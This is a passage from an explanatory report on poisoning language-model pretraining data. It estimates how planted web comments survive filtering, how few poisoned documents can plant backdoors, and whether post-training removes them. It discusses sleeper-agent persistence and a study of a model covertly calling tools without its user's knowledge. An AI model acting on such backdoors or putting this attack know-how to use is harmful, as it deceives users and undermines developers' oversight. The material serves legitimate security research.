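Some developers also use quality scores to decide how often to repeat a document. Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics, rank them by quality within each topic, drop the worst and include several copies of the best. In their example, they remove the lowest 40% and include the top 5% seven times. A poisoned page that scored well would also be repeated, giving the attacker extra copies for no extra work.

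### How much text is left

The counts for Dolma 3 show where most of the web documents disappear.

| Point in the pipeline | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After blocklists, rules and language filter | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After MinHash | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
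| In the final mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last figure makes the odds for a planted page look worse than they are. Deduplication normally keeps one copy of each text, so a page with no duplicates has to pass only the other steps. About 15% of documents passed the blocklists, rules and language filter, and about a third of the deduplicated documents entered the final mix. Together these rates imply that roughly 5% of distinct pages survive.

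Figures for other datasets are hard to compare with these because they cover different steps or count tokens instead of documents. The filters in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* left 23% of Common Crawl's documents before deduplication. Three rules that FineWeb's developers added to the standard ones removed about 10%, 12% and 4% of the tokens. The DCLM classifier alone rejects 90% of what reaches it. *FLUX* reports getting 50 billion tokens from a crawl that yielded 40 billion with DCLM's method, so the choice of pipeline can change the amount of surviving text by a quarter.

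These are rates for ordinary web pages, and planted text could do better or worse.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues measured what happens to planted text directly. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates each factor in their formula for the inclusion probability:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Graf and colleagues applied the method to comments from the public, because many otherwise unrelated websites accept them.

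Researchers took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and searched the HTML for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,200. Posting poison on real websites could have harmed people, so they worked on saved copies and replaced existing comments with their own text. The planted comments were questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average. The researchers then ran the altered pages through Resiliparse and the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3.

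| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the blocklists and rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, which is P(not filtered). The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the published factors support the lower figure. The table omits deduplication because it made no difference to how much planted text survived when Graf and colleagues added it. They tested only removing duplicate documents within their sample, which is unlikely to catch short comments on different pages.

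At this rate, an attacker who commented on randomly chosen pages would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which was enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible with automated commenting.

The filters kept 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. Both rates are close to the 5% implied by the Dolma 3 counts. So most of the rejections seem to have been due to the rest of the page rather than the comment. The language filters, for instance, rejected about 60% of the pages that reached them, presumably because many pages in the crawl are not in English.

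Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The survival rate did not rise significantly, which supports the interpretation that the surrounding page decides whether a comment survives. If so, an attacker gains little by rewriting comments, but the filters also do little to single out the attacker's text.

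Like the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia edits, the 0.13% estimate for Common Crawl is a success rate per attempt. To poison 0.13% of the crawl's documents, an attacker would have to try every page in it, which would take billions of attempts. Graf and colleagues also argue that poisoning this share would affect more data than all of Wikipedia contains, but the number of attempts needed to poison a few hundred documents is a better guide to the threat.

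### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. Attackers might otherwise use advertisements to place text on other people's websites, since advertising networks display them on many sites without asking each owner to approve the content. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser normally fills by running the page's scripts, but Common Crawl stores pages without running them. The remaining slots contained images or code that Graf and colleagues could not classify.

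Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of all slots held a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page. About 6% had text in the page itself. When they checked this text by hand, they found topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code, but nothing written by an advertiser.

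For this route, P(captured) is effectively zero. This does not apply to sponsored articles, which a publisher places on the page like any other text. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles because the site owner chooses or approves them, so they are hard to place in large numbers.

### How the estimate could be wrong

HALFLIFE counts a page as open to planting if it has comments. Its largest omission is whether a planted comment would be there at the crawler's next visit. On a real site, spam software may block the comment, a moderator may delete it, or the owner may have closed the discussion years ago. Graf and colleagues posted test comments on private installations of WordPress, the most common publishing software in their sample, and these comments reached the extracted text. But the installations had no moderators, and their default settings allowed anonymous comments. Graf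 and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate how many pages are open to attack.

Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without one. This count doesn't fit the main result. It includes twice as many comment pages as the main sample had pages of any kind, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the 23% is only a rough guide. An attacker could register accounts, but that takes more work and gives site owners another chance to stop the campaign.

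Timing reduces the odds further, because the comment must be online during a crawl that the developer uses. Dolma 3 includes nothing that Common Crawl collected after 2024, although Olmo 3 came out late in 2025. An attacker targeting Olmo 3 would have had to plant the text about a year before the model's release.

Planted comments are also likely to fail together at this stage. WordPress appeared on 85% of the comment pages, and websites that share software can share spam protection. If one spam service recognizes the campaign, it could block the comments on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues see this concentration as an opportunity for defenders.

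Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The first factor applies to an attacker who picks pages at random, 97% of which have no comments, but a program can easily check for a comment section before posting. Without that factor, about 4% of planted comments survive, and an attacker would need only about 6,300 attempts to get 250 documents through. A page that stays online may also appear in several crawls, which gives the comment more than one chance of inclusion.

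The next table shows how much the result changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same. The moderation rate is invented, because Graf and colleagues did not measure it.

| Assumption | Chance of inclusion per attempt | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues' estimate | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Only pages that need no account are open | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| The quality classifier passes 10%, as in DCLM | 0.03% | 880,000 |
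| One comment in ten stays up until the crawler arrives | 0.013% | 1.9 million |
| The attacker tries only pages with comments | 3.9% | 6,300 |

The third row is the least certain because DCLM's 10% is an average over all kinds of pages, and pages with comments may survive at a higher or lower rate. Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and they note that commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

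Extraction and filtering are the best-measured part of the estimate. They multiply the attacker's work by about 25, which is substantial but still manageable if a program does the posting. Moderation and spam protection could matter much more. If they removed 99% of the comments before the crawler arrived, even an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need over 600,000 attempts. The practicality of poisoning through comments therefore depends mainly on how many comments websites block or remove, and HALFLIFE has the least information about that.

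Developers could also block this route by having extraction programs remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Removing all comments would bring P(captured) close to zero if the program could recognize them reliably, but it would also discard useful discussions. Developers value some of these, since they use answers from a Reddit forum as examples of good text for their quality classifiers.

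### Rewriting by a language model

Besides selecting text, some developers have a language model rewrite it in a cleaner style to get more value from pages that contain useful information in poor prose. Rewriting also replaces the attacker's exact words, which could make it a stronger obstacle than any filter.

To test rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had already passed the quality filters. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked how much of the poison was left.

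| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | the trigger and the gibberish after it | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt | a word-for-word repetition after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Answering harmful requests | the content of the harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | the claim that one product or company is better | 65.3% |

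The harmful answers mostly survived, but they usually lost the trigger. Without it, the text can't teach a model to misbehave only when the trigger appears. Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it does not have this weakness.

Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors than against planted opinions, and it protects only the text that developers rewrite. Ettinger and colleagues used natural documents for the main stage of pretraining and added most of their rewritten and synthetic material in midtraining. Of the 100 billion tokens in the midtraining mix, 5.9 billion came from Reddit posts and comments that GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. The developers used only forums on academic subjects, but members of the public had written the posts and comments. A false claim in a comment could end up in a question and its answer, and so in a smaller set of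 data that developers choose for its quality. How often this would happen is unknown, because Graf and colleagues tested paraphrases of web pages rather than conversion into questions.

### Form and quality, not truth or intent

All of these steps filter text by how it is written, where it comes from or how often it appears. Even quality classifiers compare a document with examples of good writing without checking its claims against any other source. Gowtham and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may retain misinformation. Code filters have the same problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 93.6% of the code from a service set up to poison AI models passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code.

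Filters could improve at recognizing known kinds of poison, but some poison may contain little that a filter can detect. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), cited by Graf and colleagues, showed that poisoned training data can teach a model a behaviour that never appears in the data.

Checking facts would not solve the problem either. A developer might detect the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile by comparing it with an encyclopedia, but the claim that one brand of printer is better than another is an opinion that plenty of honest customers hold. A satisfied customer and an attacker could post exactly the same comment, so no filter that checks one page at a time can tell them apart. The attacker differs in intent and in the number of comments posted, which a developer could discover only by looking for patterns across many websites.

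## How much poison is needed and whether clean data dilutes it

Poisoned text that survives collection and cleaning is a tiny part of a huge corpus, so it seems natural to expect the clean text to dilute its effect. According to this dilution argument, an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. A larger corpus would then require more poisoned text, and the models with the most training data would be the safest.

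The argument looks strong at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which Zhang and colleagues usually used. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion poisoned tokens, or about 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, as Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would have to post nearly 7 billion comments.

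The way models learn also makes dilution plausible. Each weight update depends on the average error over a batch of text, so one poisoned document in a batch of a thousand contributes only a thousandth of that average. But larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Zhang and colleagues could not show how the two effects balance, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of data.

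### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the dilution argument by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) on how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

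Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, giving 12 combinations of model size and poison count. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which added 12 more combinations. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that control randomness in training, for a total of 72 models.

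The poison was meant to plant a denial-of-service backdoor. To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unlikely a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If four successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Coherent text has a low perplexity and random text a very high one. Each model continued 300 unseen excerpts with and without the trigger, and the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations measured the backdoor's strength. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly degraded.

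The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts that show the backdoor's approximate strength at the end of training.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
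| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens in each case, and the smallest model had the weakest backdoor. If the share of poison decided the outcome, the 13-billion-parameter model would have had the weakest, since its share was more than 20 times smaller than the smallest model's. With 500 documents the difference between models nearly disappeared, and all four sizes ended with a rise of between about 355 and 460.

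The timing of the effect supports the same conclusion. The poison was spread evenly, so a model halfway through training had trained on about half of it, whatever the size of its corpus. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had trained on 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, it began to climb after 45% to 75% of training, or about 110 to 190 poisoned documents. This may also explain why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended at about the point where the effect would have begun. The minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250 documents.

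These comparisons don't fully rule out dilution, because the larger models had both more parameters and more clean data, and a greater ability to learn from few examples could have hidden some dilution. The runs with half and double the data address this by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The results for the 2-billion-parameter model were similar, though its backdoor was somewhat weaker with the standard amount of data than with either half or double. Dilution would instead have made the backdoor weaker with each increase in clean data.

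A fourfold range is narrow, however, and Souly and colleagues did not repeat this check on the two larger models. The results do show that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow in proportion to the corpus. Even if it grew with the square root of the corpus, the largest model would have needed over four times as many as the smallest. Souly and colleagues could have missed a much slower increase, but it would do little to protect a developer.

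### Does the count or the number of updates matter?

A model can produce gibberish without learning anything specific, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with their language-switching backdoor, which requires the model to keep writing sensibly, but in German. They used a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and each run lasted up to 300 batches. They varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned, so overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar once runs had included the same number of poisoned examples, even when their poisoning rates were very different.

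The researchers also took copies of Pythia that had completed 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. They used the same learning rate, which sets how far the weights move after each batch, for all three copies. All three had a high ASR after four batches, so training on four times as much clean text as the first copy did not protect the third.

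A formula that the researchers fitted to the Pythia results makes the same point:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, and the formula does not include the amount of clean data. If β counts fully poisoned batches, as the values suggest, the formula gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it is useful as a summary of their data but not as a law.

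The number of poisoned examples is not the whole explanation either, because the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor when each batch contained more poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison, where a gradient step is the single adjustment of the weights after each batch. Ten poisoned examples in one batch produce one adjustment, while ten spread across ten batches produce ten, so putting them in one batch wastes some of them. The four fully poisoned batches in the second test contained about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, though for a different backdoor. But they produced only four adjustments, so the required number of steps cannot be constant either.

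In a real attack, it hardly matters whether we count poisoned documents or the gradient steps that contain them, because a small number of poisoned documents will seldom share a batch. If 250 of them fall at random among 100,000 batches, the expected number of pairs in the same batch is about 0.3, so almost every document falls in a different step.

### Why a rare trigger escapes dilution

Clean text can dilute poison only if it teaches the model something different about the same situation. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns the proportions in its data. If 250 planted pages recommend one brand of printer and 2,250 genuine pages recommend its rival, the planted pages make up 10% of the relevant text. In a corpus with ten times as many genuine pages, the planted share drops to about 1%. But if a trigger occurs only in the 250 poisoned documents and is always followed by gibberish,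 adding a trillion tokens without the trigger leaves the share of its occurrences followed by gibberish at 100%.

Real models generalize from similar contexts rather than simply counting, and the rest of the corpus trains them to continue a text sensibly. Poisoned documents have to overcome that tendency, which may be why one is not enough.

The mathematics of training helps to show where the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model's ability to predict clean text, with no trigger involved. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the error that training tries to minimize is

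L = (1 − ε) × L(clean) + ε × L(poison)

When the poisoned share ε is small, the paper proves that under standard assumptions the weights move away from their best clean values by an amount proportional to ε, and the damage on clean text grows with ε². In the paper's training runs, the relative increase in perplexity instead followed Cε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Most of the paper is an attempt to explain that discrepancy. In both the proof and the experiments, though, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks, so clean data does dilute an attack meant to make a model worse at everything.

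The proof assumes that any small movement of the weights away from the clean optimum increases the clean error. Halder and colleagues do not apply it to backdoors, but a rare trigger plausibly breaks this assumption. Some changes to the weights may affect only what the model does after the trigger. Training on text without the trigger could not reverse those changes, so the poison would be the only influence on them, however small ε is. The attacker would then need the poison to produce enough gradient steps to complete the change before training ends. This explanation fits the results of Souly and colleagues, although they did not test it directly.

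### Larger corpora and more complex behaviours

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000003% of the data. Whether they would still work has not been tested. Such a corpus is nearly 60 times larger than the largest in the experiments, and today's developers also use much more text per parameter. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which by the Chinchilla ratio would suit a model with almost 300 billion parameters, far more than Olmo 3 has.

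Souly and colleagues tested two pretraining backdoors, both simple and mostly harmless, and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, not by the exact number of examples they could insert, which is close to He et al.'s view.

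The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues give the best indication so far of how much poison a complex behaviour needs when the backdoor must survive a full course of clean post-training. They pretrained every model on 100 billion tokens, usually with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After post-training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in a user's request, but only 10.5% when it was a rare string. Both rates were measured with 32 tries allowed per prompt.

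The rare-string attack almost disappeared with less poison. The researchers tested lower poisoning rates on one training run, which began from a higher figure than the average.

| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of documents | ASR after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The last two results are in the wrong order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The gap between them is about six prompts out of roughly 1,000 tested. Even so, 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, produced a backdoor that almost never worked. The two amounts are closer when measured in tokens. The 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or 500,000 in total, compared with 420,000 for the 250 longer documents. The 250-document figure therefore does not carry over to other experiments, and studies need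 to report document length alongside the count.

The rare trigger did much worse than the natural one, even though a string that appears nowhere else in the corpus should in theory be easier to teach. The comparison is imperfect because the rare string sat in material attached to an unrelated task, while the natural trigger was part of the request itself. Still, the absence of competing text is not enough for an attack to succeed.

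Hu and colleagues trained every model on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so their experiments cannot show whether teaching a complex behaviour takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. In a commercial developer's corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the 0.1% attack would still take about 500,000 documents if the number matters, but about 75 million if the share does. Larger models seem easier to poison, since the attack success rate for the natural trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same data.

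For an agent's behaviour, the evidence that separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data comes from fine-tuning, where experiments are cheaper. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model call a software tool without its user's knowledge. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a run counted as a success if the attack success rate reached 90%. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the share of poison increased.

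The result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. It also shows that the number required depends heavily on the behaviour and the set-up. But the clean data in *SilentCall* varied only fourfold and never exceeded a few thousand examples, so the result is weak evidence about dilution at the scale of the web.

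### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make poison more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments on small models (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). They instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that produced the data, an effect called subliminal learning.

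When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the 5,000 lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With 100,000 of these clean lists added, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. By the dilution argument, the 5,000 lists should have had no effect when they made up less than 5% of the data, since they had none when they were all of it.

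Longer training does not account for the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. Among mixtures totaling 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it was absent when all of them were.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, researchers used 600 training examples in which a user called Michael received obsolete names of American birds. Models trained on these examples alone answered unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner at most 10% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure for Michael rose to about 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma, a smaller model from Google.

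Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing indicates which of them goes with the strange behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task and only weakly to the trigger. When the data also include clean examples of the same task without the trigger, only the trigger can explain the behaviour.

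The finding may not apply to web-scale pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. Clean data strengthened the poison most when it closely matched the poisoned examples in task and format, and most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular piece of poison. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, though it did not always eliminate it, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The results are more relevant to developers who check fine-tuning data for poison, because a suspicious batch that has no effect when they train on it alone may have one when they mix it with the rest.

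### Claims that compete with other text

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so the planted claims cover the same subject as other text in the corpus, and dilution should work better than it does against attacks with a trigger. Pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues partly test this. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one company over a competitor, with one pair each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

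The experiments used fixed poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The larger models had more training data, so the same rate meant more poison. This lets us compare runs with nearly equal amounts of poison but rates that differ tenfold. The token counts in the table follow from the rates and model sizes. The last column gives the rise over an unpoisoned model of the same size, before any fine-tuning.

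| Poisoned tokens | Model | Poisoning rate | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both pairs, a tenfold lower poisoning rate made almost no difference when the amount of poison was about the same. In the other results, the effect similarly grew with the number of poisoned tokens until it leveled off at around 20 points. So even without a trigger, the number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share of the data.

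There are two reasons for caution. The models in each pair differ in size as well as in data, and the larger one may have learned more from each example, which would mask some dilution. Graf and colleagues did not vary the clean data while keeping model size fixed, a check that ruled out this problem for backdoors in the smaller models. The subjects were also easy for an attacker. The unpoisoned models favoured the attacker's choice in 52% to 55% of comparisons, which is close to an even split, so the clean text had taught them hardly any opposing preference for the poison to overcome.

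In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by adding false medical text written by an AI model. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation made harmful medical answers significantly more likely. This happened even though a great deal of text contradicts false medical claims, which should make medicine harder to poison. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the article, concludes that even a small amount of planted misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

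That rate is a hundred times lower than the 0.1% in most earlier pretraining experiments, but it would still be a large amount of text in a commercial corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would be 150 million tokens, or about 89,000 documents of 1,680 tokens. Reporting the result as a share does not show that the harm depends on the share, and far fewer documents might cause the same harm. "Significantly more likely" describes an increase in the risk of a harmful answer, which is a different kind of success from a backdoor with an ASR near 100%. An attacker who wants a model to repeat one false claim reliably would need a much stronger effect.

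Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, so Alber and colleagues tested a defence that checks each answer as the model produces it. The defence compares the medical statements in the answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in nearly real time. According to NYU Langone, it works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

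The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. This figure is its sensitivity, which does not measure how often it would reject correct answers, and a hospital would need to know that too. Because the check examines answers rather than training data, its performance does not depend on how few poisoned documents caused the problem. But it works only for subjects with an agreed body of facts.

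## Whether later training removes what was planted

A model that learns a planted behaviour during pretraining goes through extensive further training before anyone uses it. He et al. expect this training to weaken or erase the behaviour. Experiments have since shown that the effect depends on the kind of later training and on what the attacker planted.

### How a planted behaviour could fade or last

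A language model uses the same weights for many of the things it has learned, so fine-tuning it to answer questions politely also changes weights that the planted behaviour depends on. Clean data has no examples that reinforce that behaviour, so these changes can add up until it stops working. Neural networks often lose one skill in this way while learning another.

The opposing argument is that clean data without the trigger cannot correct the model's response to it, which is also why a rare trigger escapes dilution.

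Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability of the planted behaviour is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is the model's general tendency towards the behaviour, and b is the extra push from the trigger. Say that poisoning leaves a at −3 and b at 6. The model then shows the behaviour on 95% of triggered prompts and 5% of all others. Clean training penalizes that 5% and so lowers a, but it cannot change b, because t is 0 in every clean example. If a falls to −8, the behaviour appears on only 0.03% of ordinary prompts and on 12% of triggered ones. Most of the backdoor has gone, although the trigger pushes the model as hard as before.

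The formula also suggests why the remainder would be hard to remove. Each clean example lowers a in proportion to how probable the behaviour still is without the trigger, so once that probability is near zero, further examples barely lower it. In a real network a and b are not separate weights, so clean training can also damage the link between the trigger and the behaviour, but only as a side effect.

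Belief manipulation has no trigger, so any clean example on the same subject can correct the planted opinion directly. Planted opinions should therefore fade faster than backdoors if later training includes examples on their subject.

### What the claim about preference learning rests on

He and colleagues write that preference learning can "dilute or neutralize" the effects of poisoned instruction data, and that the threat is much smaller by the time a developer releases the model. They cite two papers for this, but neither paper measured it.

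Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted backdoors with as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples. In a footnote, they mention RLHF as an emerging technique that developers may apply after instruction tuning, but say their paper covers only instruction tuning. Their defences also take effect during instruction tuning, either by filtering the data or by limiting how much the model can learn from it, for example by training a smaller model or making fewer passes over the data.

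The other paper comes closer. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2024), Qiang, Zhou and colleagues poisoned about 40 instruction examples, 1% of the training set, and then tried two remedies. They added two clean worked examples to the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned the poisoned model further on clean examples from the same instruction datasets. They report that both remedies reduced the damage. The further fine-tuning is a kind of later training, but not preference learning. The test also favoured the defender, because the clean examples covered the same tasks that the attacker had poisoned.

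He and colleagues were therefore making a prediction, which was reasonable in early 2025. Testing it directly would require poisoning the instruction data, fine-tuning a model on it, and comparing the attack success rate before and after preference learning.

### Backdoors and safety training

The "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already come close to such a test. They fine-tuned models on malicious data to plant backdoors, then safety-trained the models on clean data, and the backdoors survived. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, backdoors were more likely to last in larger models.

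This counts against the view that safety training neutralizes whatever came before it. But the experiment assumed an unusually powerful attacker, one who could add poison between pretraining and safety training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could do this. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove the effects of poisoning, but not that an outsider could poison a model this way.

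Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the code for the Allen Institute's OLMo models and 100 billion tokens from Dolma. They usually poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, and trained separate models for each of four attack goals. All the models then went through SFT and DPO on two public datasets, OpenAssistant for helpfulness and HH-RLHF for safety. The researchers called an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both stages.

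| Aim | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | share of triggered prompts that produce gibberish | up to 100% |
| Repeating the prompt | largest share of the prompt leaked in ten tries | more than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models |
| Belief manipulation | whether the planted answer is the more probable one | measurable shift |
| Answering harmful requests | share of unsafe answers | no lasting success |

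Denial of service persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The two experiments involved similar amounts of poison, but only Zhang and colleagues post-trained their models.

The fourth aim failed even though the clean data did not contain the trigger. A likely reason is that the safety training directly opposed it. The harmful requests in the poison came from HH-RLHF, and SFT and DPO used the same dataset to teach the models to answer such requests safely. What the models learned from requests without the trigger seems to have carried over to requests with it. In the formula above, a fell far enough to outweigh b. Some of the backdoor remained, since the 7-billion-parameter model answered a triggered request with incoherent text on the subject rather than refusing.

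By the same reasoning, denial of service should have failed too, because every clean example trains a model to answer coherently. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why it didn't. Gibberish may be so easy to learn that the trigger has a much stronger effect before post-training starts. Most attackers would find a universal way around a model's refusals far more useful than gibberish, but that was the only attack in this experiment that ordinary post-training defeated.

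### More pretraining on clean text

A planted behaviour may also fade before post-training begins, while the model continues to pretrain on clean text. Souly and colleagues tested this with their language-switching backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Once nearly every triggered prompt produced German, they removed the poison from the data and trained for at least 1,700 more batches, during which the attack success rate fell slowly.

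Souly and colleagues did this with three versions of the backdoor, all of which started near 100%. They weakened at different speeds, and one dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. Souly and colleagues declined to say what caused the differences because they had only three cases to compare.

The clean training in this test was short. The researchers started with a model halfway through pretraining, with about 71,000 batches left, and the 1,700 batches of clean training were about 2% of that. A slow decline over that period could become a large one by the end of pretraining, and the researchers think that clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

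However, poison from the web would normally be scattered throughout the training data. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random places in a corpus, on average only about 0.4% of the training comes after the last one, so most of the forgetting would have to happen between documents. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch, these gaps averaged about a billion tokens, and the denial-of-service backdoor still built up from one document to the next. This means the model forgot at least this simple behaviour more slowly than it learned it.

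### Supervised fine-tuning

In the experiments that measured each stage separately, supervised fine-tuning weakened planted behaviours more than any later stage. In one case, though, it exposed a backdoor that had hardly appeared before.

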